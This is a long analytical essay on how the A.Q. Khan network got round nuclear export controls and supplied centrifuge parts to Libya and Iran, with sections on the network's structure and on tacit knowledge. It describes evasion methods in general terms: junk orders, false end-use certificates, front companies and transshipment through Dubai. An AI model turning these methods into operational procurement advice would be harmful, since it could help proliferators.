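Khan's buyers also hid listed items among harmless ones. By the late 1970s, intelligence agencies in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain knew that he was approaching Urenco's suppliers, and NSG members began to work out what his laboratory needed. *KRL Junk Orders* (Lewis, 2005) quotes a report by the journalist Mark Hibbs in which a government analyst said that the buyers then turned more and more to "ordering large amounts of junk" to conceal the items they wanted. In some cases they first ordered a few useful items along with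 similar ones they did not need. Once those shipments had cleared customs and the buyer had a good record, they ordered only the useful items. Western officials told Hibbs that the orders included tubes for which Pakistan's centrifuge programme had no apparent use.

This account relies on unnamed officials and intelligence documents cited by one journalist, and it concerns purchases for Pakistan, not Khan's foreign sales. It is still plausible, because a customs officer checks a consignment against a list and has no reason to know which of several nearly identical tubes matters. Russell and Boureston describe a similar method, in which Pakistan's buyers mislabelled critical components on long lists of useless materials.

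Even a perfect list would have had another weakness, because officials judged each export alone. Blackford's example is a flow-forming lathe, which shapes metal into thin-walled tubes. It has many civil uses, so an application to export one looks innocent. If the same buyer has just bought maraging steel in another country, the lathe looks like part of a centrifuge programme. But the second country's officials would not normally know about the first sale, since members did not report approvals to each other. Forden argues that the network exploited this by splitting production among companies and countries. The Malaysian police made the same point in SCOPE's defence, saying that nobody could identify the device without seeing much more of it.

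### Suppliers outside the group

Malaysia had joined the NPT but neither the Zangger Committee nor the NSG. It had not been a major supplier of nuclear-related technology, or been seen as one. Yet the Malaysian company SCOPE made thousands of precision parts for Libya, and its contract covered about 15 per cent of all the components the network planned to deliver. Carlton Thorne, an export-control specialist quoted by Blackford, wrote that any country with a machine-tool shop could supply components on the trigger list. Membership in the two groups reflected which countries had built nuclear plants in the 1970s, but by the late 1990s many more had factories that could make the parts.

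After the seizure, the Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, because the country's atomic energy act did not cover the parts. They added that the NPT did not control centrifuge components either. Blackford thinks no member of the Zangger Committee could plausibly have claimed this, since a centrifuge component is an obvious case of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment. But the treaty contains no list of such equipment, and Malaysia had never accepted the committee's list, so its defence was at least arguable. Malaysia had also long criticised the NSG as discriminatory. Many developing countries agreed, arguing that the group's dual-use list went beyond the NPT and restricted the access to peaceful technology that the treaty guarantees.

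Pakistan's absence was more serious. It had not joined the treaty or the supplier groups, and before 2004 it had made no explicit international commitment to control its exports. Albright and Hinderstein report that some of the P-1 centrifuges Iran received in the mid-1990s had been retired from Pakistan's own programme. European licensing officials had no say over those machines. Their chance to intervene had come some twenty years earlier, when Pakistan was buying in Europe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), that buying began in August 1975, when a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Once Pakistan could make centrifuges itself, the NSG's rules could only slow its purchases of additional parts and materials.

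The United Arab Emirates was also outside the system. Goods passed through Dubai's free zone with few meaningful checks, and the country had little clear obligation to inspect them. Most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had gone through Dubai, some more than once.

### Members that did not enforce the rules

South Africa had joined both supplier groups and had a law against nuclear proliferation, but its officials allowed Tradefin, a local engineering company working for the network, to export a Spanish-made flow-forming lathe to Dubai. The lathe, which was on the NSG's dual-use list, later turned up in Libya. Spain most likely never approved a sale to Libya, Blackford writes, but the machine still passed through at least two NSG members on the way. South African officials apparently did not know that Tradefin was also making centrifuge equipment until foreign investigators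 told them. Turkey, another NSG member, failed to stop workshops assembling centrifuge motors for the network.

Harald Müller, a German arms control specialist, wrote of the NSG in 1997 that "it is the older members that appear to cause the major problems", rather than newer members with weak administrations. West Germany's record in the 1980s supports him. *False End-User Statements*, a set of cases from the Institute for Science and International Security on exportcontrols.info, describes how the German company H+H Metalform applied to export "separator parts" to India. The attached drawings carried stamps from the engine division of an Indian aircraft manufacturer, and one bore the name Prithvi, an Indian ballistic missile. The parts were for the missile's engine. German officials accepted the stated use without question.

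According to PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, Germany later prosecuted a number of people for illegal nuclear exports to Pakistan, mostly for uranium enrichment. Germany also tightened its rules after the scandal over Iraq. Albright finds that governments across the West closed particular loopholes only after a major scandal, and that companies' vigilance often faded soon afterwards. To enforce controls, governments had to provide staff and give up sales immediately, while the benefit was preventing a bomb that somebody else might build years later. Blackford cites a study of 20 states which found that economic and political considerations influenced how well governments applied their controls more than fear of proliferation did.

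### Buyers who were not what they claimed

End-use certificates work when the buyer has something to lose by lying. A state with a secret weapons programme expects to lie, and it can create companies for the purpose. In the 1970s Pakistan described its centrifuge plant as a textile factory, and its nuclear programme used hundreds of Pakistani companies as nominal users of sensitive goods. In 1999 the United States published a list of suspect foreign buyers that included more than 90 in Pakistan, and exporters needed a licence to send them anything. But a buyer can evade such a list by registering a new company.

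Exporters were supposed to be a second check, since they know their products and meet their customers, but some joined in the deception. In 1987 H+H sold Iraq nine flow-forming machines, mostly for making rocket casings. The company and its customer knew that German officials would not approve a military use, so they described the machines as equipment for making milk and oil separators, and repeated this in every later application. H+H had a strong financial motive. According to Albright, it had seven employees and annual sales of about one million marks in 1984, and a 1987 contract with Iraq was worth 27.4 million marks, including seven million in profit.

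The network needed fewer accomplices to supply Libya. Its workshops sent finished components under a false certificate to Dubai, where people repackaged them and sent them on. Officials in the exporting country could not follow the goods any further. Some manufacturers also believed the cover story. SCOPE, for example, thought it was making parts for the petroleum industry.

Honest suppliers had a different problem, because suspicious inquiries were rare and hard to spot. Russell and Boureston cite a European company that calculated in 2010 that only 0.1 per cent of its inquiries raised any suspicion. A careful buyer will also try to make an inquiry look ordinary.

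### Why membership reduced scrutiny

NSG members trusted each other's controls, so goods moved between them with little checking, and for some items without a licence. This was sensible as long as every member controlled what left its territory, but South Africa and Turkey did not do so reliably. Companies there could buy from stricter members, in Albright and Hinderstein's words, "essentially without checks on their potential end use". The workshops in Turkey, for example, imported subcomponents from Europe and elsewhere.

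Blackford describes how this worked in a separate case involving Asher Karni, a trader who was buying triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. These fast electrical switches have medical uses but can also set off a nuclear weapon. Karni allegedly first approached a French company, which told him that a sale to Pakistan needed a licence. He then went to an American company and gave the destination as South Africa, which required no licence. In 2003 South African officials let the switches go on to Pakistan. The switches did no harm because the American authorities, acting on a tip, had arranged to disable them. France would have notified the other members if it had refused Karni a licence, but he never applied for one, and members had no system for reporting informal refusals.

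Karni would have faced closer questions if South Africa had been outside the NSG. Admitting a country such as Malaysia would have committed its government to the trigger list, but if the government then enforced the rules badly, companies there would have gained easier access to European and American goods. Albright and Hinderstein report that the United States and other leading members were reluctant to admit more countries until existing members improved their controls.

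### The defenders' reply

Blackford makes the best case for the controls. He argues that if they had not worked at least in part, Iran and Libya might have bought what they needed from established suppliers. He adds that the traditional suppliers have not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. In the 1950s and 1960s, France sold Israel a reactor and a plutonium separation plant, which became the core of Israel's weapons programme. The controls may not be the only reason for this change, because governments and companies also had commercial reasons to keep enrichment technology to themselves. But Iran's failure to buy from other governments suggests that the refusals mattered.

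Evasion also cost money. Khan told the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* in 1999 that Pakistan had depended mainly on front companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore, which charged commissions of 15 to 25 per cent. Khan despised Western controls and had reason to understate the cost of evading them, so the true figure may have been higher. Russell and Boureston report that Pakistan paid inflated prices to persuade suppliers to overlook licensing rules, and the junk orders would have added to the cost. But even a much larger premium would not have deterred a government that wanted a bomb.

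Lost time and poor quality probably did more harm to these programmes. A buyer who has to hide the purpose of a purchase cannot easily return a faulty part, ask the manufacturer for help or rely on the next delivery. Iran could complain about its poor P-1 components only to the network. The need for secrecy could even make a buyer refuse a willing seller. In 1987 two German companies offered to sell Iraq a foundry for about $120 million, which its weapons programme wanted. According to Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation, the companies knew that the foundry was not for peaceful use and offered to help disguise the export. Iraq declined after Hamza reported that they had seen through his cover story.

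C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020), a study of customs and trade data, found that Pakistani nuclear buyers, who face strict controls, are more likely to purchase through transshipment hubs, where goods change hands or ships on the way to their real destination. Of the 33 leading suppliers to Pakistan's known buyers, 34 per cent were in mainland China and 18 per cent in Hong Kong. The controls had made Pakistan buy through more roundabout routes, but it was still buying over forty years after it first approached a Dutch company.

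The defenders' argument is weakest for the network's last years. Iran had to do much of its own buying in the 1990s, which took skill and time. In 2000 Libya ordered a complete plant, with a workshop to make spare parts and technical help for its operators. The controls still made the components harder to obtain, but the network's brokers now dealt with that difficulty for Libya, which only had to pay them.

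## Dispersed production: who made the parts and what held the network together

Libya negotiated its purchases at meetings in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai between 1997 and 2002. Khan brought Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who organised the deliveries. This account comes from a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), which relies largely on what Tahir told investigators.

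The final order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges required about a million parts, at about a hundred per machine. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the network divided the work among about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, choosing each for the materials and machine tools its components required. Including smaller manufacturers and shippers, the network extended to the thirteen countries that the IAEA names: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

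### The factory in Malaysia

In 2001 Tahir planned to make some of the parts in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, a Turkish former employee of the German company Siemens. He changed his mind and offered the work to SCOPE, a new subsidiary of a Malaysian company that served the oil industry. SCOPE's factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff, who normally machined parts for cars and for the oil and gas industry. They thought Tahir's order was more oil and gas work.

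Tahir also sent the factory a consultant, Urs Tinner, so the staff did not need to know what a centrifuge was. Tinner, whose father was a Swiss engineer alleged to have dealt with Khan since the 1980s, worked there full time from April 2002. He imported and installed the machine tools, some of them through his father and his brother's company, and recommended buying the uncontrolled aluminium. Staff told the police that he took back the drawings for each component as soon as they had finished it, and that he erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. He left in October 2003, the month the authorities seized the cargo of the *BBC China*, and reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

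SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Since there were about a hundred types in all, this is consistent with Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that the factory was responsible for 15 per cent of the parts. The police list nine types of SCOPE part in the seized containers, a little over 25,000 pieces in all. There were exactly 2,208 copies of each of three types, so the cargo probably held partial sets for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered.

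The police valued SCOPE's order at about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) cites an estimate that Libya's purchases brought the network about $100 million, so SCOPE received about 3 per cent of the money for 15 per cent of the parts. The comparison is rough, since Libya's payments also covered its earlier centrifuges and the weapon documents, but it suggests that Libya paid mainly for designs, difficult components and organisation, and that the network could have replaced SCOPE at little expense.

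### Turkish electrical parts and South African pipework

The workshops in Turkey assembled power supplies and ring magnets as well as centrifuge motors. Tahir named Jireh as a supplier there and alleged that an engineer, Selim Alguadis, had provided electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. Braun and Chyba name a Turkish electrical company, Elektronik Kontrol Aletleri, that reportedly bought motors and frequency converters for the network. They also cite a newspaper report in which a Turkish businessman denied such claims. By their account, the Turkish parts were also aboard the *BBC China*, but nobody found them until the ship reached Tripoli in March 2004. They were probably in the container that the authorities had missed.

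In South Africa, Tradefin Engineering built the equipment that feeds uranium hexafluoride into the centrifuges and removes it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, the system could serve 1,000 centrifuges. According to the IAEA, Libya had ordered the supporting equipment for all 10,000 centrifuges, so the newspaper may have been describing one section of the plant.

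Tradefin failed to make the steel rotors, the hardest part of the order, and no other workshop delivered any. Dividing production made each consignment look harmless, but it made the whole plant depend on the workshop with the hardest job.

### A machine shop for Libya

The network also sold Libya a precision workshop, known as Machine Shop 1001, so that it could make centrifuge parts itself. Libya acquired the workshop in late 2001. Most of the equipment came from or through Spain and Italy and reached Libya by way of Dubai. The network included detailed manufacturing instructions for many of the parts.

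Accounts of the workshop's purpose differ. The police report describes it as a place to make components that Libya could not obtain abroad. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the original plan was to make spare parts and additional centrifuges after the network delivered the first 10,000. They think the workshop might later have had to make any of the original components that the network could not supply. After Tradefin's failure, that would have included the rotors.

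Tahir said that Peter Griffin, a British businessman with interests in Dubai, had drawn up the layout and supplied a lathe and a furnace. He also alleged that Griffin had twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to attend courses in Spain on operating the lathe. Tahir also named Gotthard Lerch, who had worked for the German vacuum company Leybold Heraeus. Lerch allegedly tried to buy pipes from South Africa for the workshop but failed to get them, although Libya had already paid.

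The workshop would have given the hardest manufacturing job to the participant with the least experience. Libya had needed about three years to spin one ready-made L-1, and a lathe course teaches only a small part of what a centrifuge manufacturer must know. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that if nobody had exposed the network, Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years and then produced significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. Their estimate seems optimistic because it assumes somebody would have solved the rotor problem.

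### Tahir and the Dubai companies

Tahir took over his family's Dubai business, SMB Group, after his father died in 1985, and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. There he met Khan and some of the Europeans who were supplying it with centrifuge components. By his own account, he began to work on Khan's foreign sales in 1994 or 1995, when Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. He moved them through Dubai on an Iranian company's ship. The Iranian buyer paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went into an apartment Khan used on his visits to the city.

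The two men also became close. The Washington Times (2004), citing an anonymous Malaysian official, reported that Khan had travelled to Malaysia for the wedding of the reputed middleman in the Libyan deal. Tahir married a Malaysian woman in 1998, which gave him permanent residency in the country where he later placed the order for the aluminium parts.

For the Libyan order, the Dubai companies served mainly as addresses. SCOPE sent its four main shipments to Aryash Trading Company. A delivery note from August 2002 names a different buyer, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the goods sent to a third company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The ownership of these companies is also unclear. The Malaysian police believed Griffin had once owned Gulf Technical Industries and his son had taken over its management, while Braun and Chyba describe Tahir as its controlling shareholder. The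 police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported anything to Libya. SCOPE's paperwork covered shipments only as far as Dubai, where Tahir arranged the next stage.

An article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research project, offers a reason for this dependence on one city. It compares Khan's networks for supplying Pakistan, Libya and Iran, and argues that a network's geography depends most on whether its coordinator can use a state's resources. A coordinator with them can avoid hostile countries and commercial shippers, and so can spread shipments over many routes. One without them needs ports, shipping companies and tolerant local officials, and tends to concentrate traffic where those are available. Dubai suited Khan's brokers for these reasons.

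But some deliveries to Libya did not go through Dubai. Tahir said Khan had told him that flights from Pakistan carried centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride directly to Libya in 2001 and 2002. Tahir thought a Pakistani airline had carried the uranium. The IAEA traced the route of the hexafluoride but could not confirm its origin, and Braun and Chyba cite a press report that 1.7 tonnes of it came from North Korea. If Tahir was right about the flights, Khan could still use some of Pakistan's resources when he needed them.

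### Who knew what the parts were for

Only some of the participants knew that they were working on an enrichment plant, and the evidence about their knowledge varies in quality.

| Participant | What they apparently knew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tahir | The purpose and the customer | His own statements to the Malaysian police |
| Johan Meyer of Tradefin | That the equipment was for an enrichment plant | His admission to South African prosecutors |
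| Urs Tinner | Probably the purpose | His removal of drawings and computer files; Tahir's account |
| European suppliers who had worked with Khan since the 1980s | The possible purpose, in some cases | The conclusion of the Malaysian police, who do not say which suppliers |
| SCOPE's managers and staff | Only the story about oil and gas | Police interviews and company records |
| The company in Singapore that sold the aluminium | Nothing beyond an ordinary sale, as far as anyone has shown | The metal needed no licence |

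Meyer's admission is the most reliable evidence because it harmed his own case, although a suspect may also cooperate in the hope of leniency. It led to further arrests in South Africa. Tahir's statements are harder to assess. Malaysia detained him and by June 2008 was preparing to release him, according to Taipei Times (2008), which reported no charge against him. His account was also incomplete. He dated Libya's approach to Khan to 1997, but Libya had renewed its contacts with the network in 1995. His dates for the shipment to Iran, however, agree with the agency's.

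The police's finding that SCOPE was innocent needs particular care, because the biggest shareholder in its parent company was the son of the prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi. Abdullah promised an investigation "without fear or favour", according to AFP's *PM vows 'no favours' probe into son's alleged Libyan nuclear link* (2004). But he had called the components "generic" (Dawn, *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*, 2004) two weeks before the police reached much the same conclusion. The police also had an interest in directing attention abroad, and they ended their report by hoping that the IAEA would investigate several Europeans.

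Even so, the finding is probably right about the factory's staff. Tinner would have had less reason to collect the drawings and erase the files if the people around him had known what they were making. Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not confidently identify the parts from photographs, which supports the police's point that they were hard to recognise. The finding is less certain for the managers. Albright and Hinderstein also thought that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the network's activities, but they relied on the same police investigation, so their opinion does not independently confirm it.

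Outsiders could learn only so much from the companies, because an honest manager at SCOPE knew of nothing to report and the people who could have reported the order were profiting from it. A government that wanted to stop the parts had to find someone like Tahir or Tinner, or learn about the order from the Libyan side.

### Was the network decentralised?

The Malaysian police described "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy", which is accurate about command. The brokers ran their own businesses, made their own profits and could decline a job. Manufacturing was also decentralised, and the network could replace a workshop fairly easily, as Tahir did when he moved work from Turkey to Malaysia.

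Design and coordination were much more concentrated than production. The IAEA traced the centrifuge know-how to a single source, and Tahir dealt with the customer, the consultant at SCOPE and the shippers. Albright and Hinderstein describe him as the chief organiser and "money man" for the sales to Iran and Libya. Besides Khan and Tahir, the police report lists only seven middlemen by country, one of whom had died. Even in this small group, some people were replaceable. Tahir recommended Tinner for the job at SCOPE after deciding that Griffin, who had written a feasibility study for the factory, was unsuitable. Tinner then installed one of the machine tools that Griffin had recommended.

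Two articles from the years after the network's exposure reach different conclusions about whether such a network can survive losing its central figures.

Braun and Chyba distinguish two ways in which nuclear technology reaches new states. In first-tier proliferation, it comes from states or companies within the formal supplier groups. In second-tier proliferation, developing countries outside those groups trade with one another, in networks that Braun and Chyba call "proliferation rings". Their main example is the exchange between Pakistan and North Korea, each of which had something the other lacked. North Korea provided a missile, which Pakistan tested under its own name in April 1998, and Khan's laboratory reportedly began to send centrifuge blueprints and components to North Korea that year. Braun and Chyba fear that, as such trade grows, developing countries will build up their own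 technology and industry until they no longer need first-tier suppliers. Export controls would then become "moot", and new weapons programmes would cost less and take less time.

If Braun and Chyba are right, arresting a few brokers solves little, because states that have acquired the technology can deal with each other directly. They still want stronger export controls, but they expect policy to depend more and more on why governments want weapons, including regional security, national prestige, and what a state gains or loses by staying in the NPT.

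Montgomery (2005) argues in *Ringing in Proliferation* that the networks are shaped like a star, with a hub and spokes. The shape determines what happens when a member is removed. In a star with one hub and thirteen outer members, every route between two outer members passes through the hub, so removing the hub isolates all thirteen, while removing an outer member leaves the other twelve connected. If the same fourteen members formed a ring, with each connected to two neighbours, removing any one would leave the others connected in a chain.

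Montgomery attributes the star shape to tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully convey in drawings. A state that has bought centrifuge designs still needs help from people who have built and run the machines, so it keeps returning to the source and has little expertise of its own to pass on. He notes that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not significantly shortened their development times. Passages quoted by the blog Duck of Minerva describe the networks as "highly centralized" and much less effective than some analysts claimed. Montgomery was arguing against analysts who thought that only aggressive export controls or regime change could stop determined states linked by decentralised networks.

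His hubs are states such as Pakistan, not individuals like Khan. He therefore recommends that the United States offer these states diplomatic, social and economic benefits, combined with credible threats and clear limits. His article does not show that arresting one scientist would be enough. The hub state would still have its laboratory, machines and trained staff, and sales could resume if its government wanted them or failed to prevent them.

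The Libyan order supports Montgomery's description of the network better than Braun and Chyba's forecast. Even with production in Malaysia, the network still depended on first-tier suppliers. SCOPE's main machine tools came from Britain and France, its consultant was Swiss, and its aluminium came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The network also relied on a few skilled people it could not replace, and the rotors never arrived. But Braun and Chyba were writing about where such trade might lead, and a single order from 2000 cannot refute that. North Korea's reported help with Syria's reactor is the kind of trade between developing countries that they had in mind.

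The network kept supplying Libya after two setbacks. Pakistan's government forced Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001, yet the largest deliveries to Libya began in December 2002. By then the brokers had the drawings and the contracts, and they could carry on without his official position. Two weeks after the network lost the *BBC China*'s cargo, Tahir, by his own account, sent another consignment of Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai, and it reached Libya. The supply ended only after Libya had renounced its programme and governments had begun to arrest the central figures. Because the network lost its customer and its organisers within a few months of each other, nobody can say how long it would have lasted if Libya had continued to pay.

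The arrests also came too late to affect Iran, whose engineers had already learned how to use the technology. Iran filled its plant at Natanz after Khan's confession, largely with machines from its own workshops. Removing the central figures can keep a network from equipping its next customer, and it would have hurt Libya, which had no rotors and few experienced engineers.

In 2005, Albright and Hinderstein had little confidence that parts of the network would not form again. Electronic copies of its designs make that easier because they can remain after the people who made them are arrested. In a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery accepts that digital formats could help technologies such as 3-D printing and AI spread more easily, but he argues that such technologies do not by themselves help or hinder proliferation. If he is right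 about tacit knowledge, anyone who obtained the files would still need people who could turn them into working machines.

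## Individual experts and the knowledge that drawings do not carry

Montgomery's argument about tacit knowledge depends on what particular people did for the Khan network. A person can help a weapons programme as an insider who takes secret designs they have access to, an engineer who makes the machines work or teaches others to, or a broker who knows which companies make the parts and which will sell them without asking much. Khan was an insider in the Netherlands and later directed a brokerage, and several of his European associates combined engineering with selling.

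### Khan at a Dutch subcontractor

From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that belonged to the Stork group and did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. *Part 1*, the first in a series of posts about Khan based on archive documents, summarises a British government file on his time there. According to the file, FDO gave Khan secret papers on the centrifuge project through a misunderstanding, although he was cleared only for "restricted" material. But according to another passage in the file, he did have clearance for secret work. A Joint Commission of the three Urenco governments was supposed to approve any outsider on the project, but the security officer responsible never informed it and later had to retire.

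Khan spent 16 days translating documents about the German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo. He also spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and a witness saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home to translate, and his wife helped.

The Dutch security check was designed to protect classified papers, not to stop a technology from spreading to other countries, and Dutch officials may not have thought of Pakistan as a risk at the time. The British file contains no grounds for believing that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have prompted him to start, but a check at the time of hiring could not have detected that, and nobody reviewed his access afterwards. The post concludes that "stole" describes only part of what happened, because the Dutch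 had handed Khan information he should never have seen. This is a fair reading of the file, though Britain was a partner in Urenco and had some interest in emphasising Dutch mistakes.

FDO took Khan off the centrifuge work in 1975, after security concerns arose, and he left for Pakistan that December. He denied passing on the documents he had translated, but Pakistan's centrifuges suggest that he did. Most accounts trace Pakistan's P-2 to the German machine.

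The supplier contacts Khan took with him were useful almost immediately. In the second half of the 1970s Pakistan bought inverters and 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, gives the number of tubes as 6,500. Khan visited the factory that made the tubes, and could still travel to the Netherlands because the Dutch did not understand how serious the case was until 1979. FDO also did business with him. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a collection of documents released under Dutch freedom of information law, includes a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan and a letter in which the company recommended Khan.

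From Pakistan, Khan wrote to former colleagues and used intermediaries to ask for more centrifuge information, so what he had taken was evidently incomplete. He or his associates also offered FDO staff trips to Pakistan, presumably because a visiting engineer could explain things that were not in the drawings.

### Frits Veerman's warnings

In September 1976 Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, reported that Khan had asked him the year before to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on whether the state had wronged Veerman, gives a careful chronology of his warnings.

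| Date | What Veerman did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously about a foreign colleague | No action that he noticed |
| 1976 | Told his manager in general terms, during a car journey, that he was surprised by the colleague's access | No recorded action |
| September 1976 | Gave the parent company's directors specific details about Khan, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, present | The BVD kept a short note |
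| Mid-1977 | Showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked for photographs of secret material | According to Veerman, a director said it would be better to burn the letter; he refused to hand it over |
| October 1977 | | FDO applied to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he left in July 1978 |
| July–August 1979 | Gave the BVD his correspondence with Khan and a tape recording | A government working group reported on the affair in October |

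Veerman's accounts varied. In 1980 he told the police that he had warned his managers while Khan was still at FDO, but the working group dated his first warning to September 1976. The ministry accepts that he made the anonymous calls in 1975, but could not establish whether he named Khan. He recalled about thirty interviews with the BVD, but its files contain evidence of three. These discrepancies do not undermine his main claim, since a BVD note confirms that he reported Khan in 1976.

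Two Dutch bodies examined Veerman's dismissal and seem to disagree. The National Ombudsman found in 1986 that it was not directly connected with the information he had given the BVD, the Dutch security service. In 2020 the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found it plausible that FDO had dismissed him because of his reports. They may both be right, because the ombudsman was examining the BVD and the authority was examining his employer. Veerman died in February 2021. A minister's letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022), expressed regret that he had waited so long for recognition. It offered no compensation because the ministry had found no evidence that the state had harmed him.

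A quicker response to Veerman's detailed warning would probably not have kept the designs out of Pakistan. By September 1976 Khan had been gone for nine months and had already founded his laboratory at Kahuta. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the case, also doubts that the Dutch could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, although he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped him. But the warning came early enough for the Dutch to interfere with what Khan did next. They could have refused him entry, warned his former colleagues and examined FDO's exports while Pakistan still depended heavily on European suppliers.

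The legal response was slow. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, the Dutch justice authorities announced a criminal investigation of Khan in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because they could not have had him extradited. They also opened preliminary inquiries into FDO and the Tilburg company Van Doorne's Transmissie. A court convicted Khan in his absence in November 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. The criminal file has since disappeared. The full text of the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* became public only in December 2005.

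### The Tinners, Lerch, Wisser and Griffin

A centrifuge rotor spins in a vacuum, so the vacuum industry trained people whose skills were useful to Khan. Gotthard Lerch worked in the 1970s and early 1980s for Leybold Heraeus, a German company. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the company and its sister companies were major suppliers to secret nuclear programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan until it reformed in the early 1990s. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had handled exports for a vacuum equipment manufacturer. Investigators already suspected him of supplying centrifuge-related goods to Pakistan and Iraq when the Malaysian police named him in 2004.

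Tinner was both an engineer and a broker. The police report, as summarised by Arab News, alleges that he prepared centrifuge components and found materials for them. His sons each took over part of this work, Urs as the consultant at SCOPE and Marco as a supplier of its machine tools. Lerch allegedly tried and failed to buy pipes for the workshop as his part in the Libyan order. This was a broker's job, but it needed someone who understood what the workshop was for.

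Gerhard Wisser, a German who owned Krisch Engineering in South Africa, had a long history with other members of the network. German police arrested him in August 2004 over his alleged role in producing centrifuge parts in South Africa for Libya. He could offer the network his company and his knowledge of who in South Africa could do the work.

Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer who worked with Wisser, told the journalist Steve Coll that he was three years from retirement and that "rocking the boat at that stage was simply not an option" (interview excerpted in Perkovich, 2006, *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*). If he went to the authorities, he expected to lose his job and part of his pension and to become unemployable. About two years into the work he realised that the customers must be in the Middle East. He then reassured himself that the plant would yield about one bomb a year and that its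 owner would need two centuries to catch up with Israel. Libya actually wanted a plant that could make about ten bombs a year.

Geiges may have been making excuses after the fact, but his fear was realistic. Veerman had reported his suspicions and lost his job, and a Dutch authority recognised him as a whistleblower only after more than forty years.

Peter Griffin, the British supplier who allegedly planned Libya's machine shop, had sold equipment to Pakistan's programme for years. He was valuable because he knew which machines a centrifuge workshop needed and who made them. His son denied that either he or his father had broken the law. Explaining his reasons to Coll, Griffin said that the world would be safer if every country had "a big stick". He also thought that the nuclear states wanted to keep the technology to control the energy market after the oil ran out. Perkovich thinks that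 the network's suppliers were motivated mainly by greed and used the unequal treatment of nuclear and non-nuclear states to justify it.

Heinz Mebus, a German engineer who died before the investigations, was allegedly involved in talks between Khan and Iran about centrifuge designs in 1984 or 1985. That would place their first contact two or three years before the 1987 deal. Much of the information investigators had about these men in 2004 and 2005 was allegation, and some of it came from Tahir, who had reason to spread the blame.

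### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied it to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can.

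Their argument begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The two sociologists explained in The Independent that its physicists expected getting enough plutonium or enriched uranium to be difficult and making a bomb from it to be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the work would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

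Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, draws on their research and adds cases of his own to show what happened when others tried to repeat the work. The Soviet Union had detailed documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to test a bomb. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but it also had to work out much of the process again. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed.

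Nuclear weapon designers also described a kind of judgement that took years to acquire. A very good physicist needed about ten years to become an independent designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level. Designers needed this judgement because their computer models were unreliable. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests were done to check the models rather than a particular weapon, and designers were often satisfied if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction.

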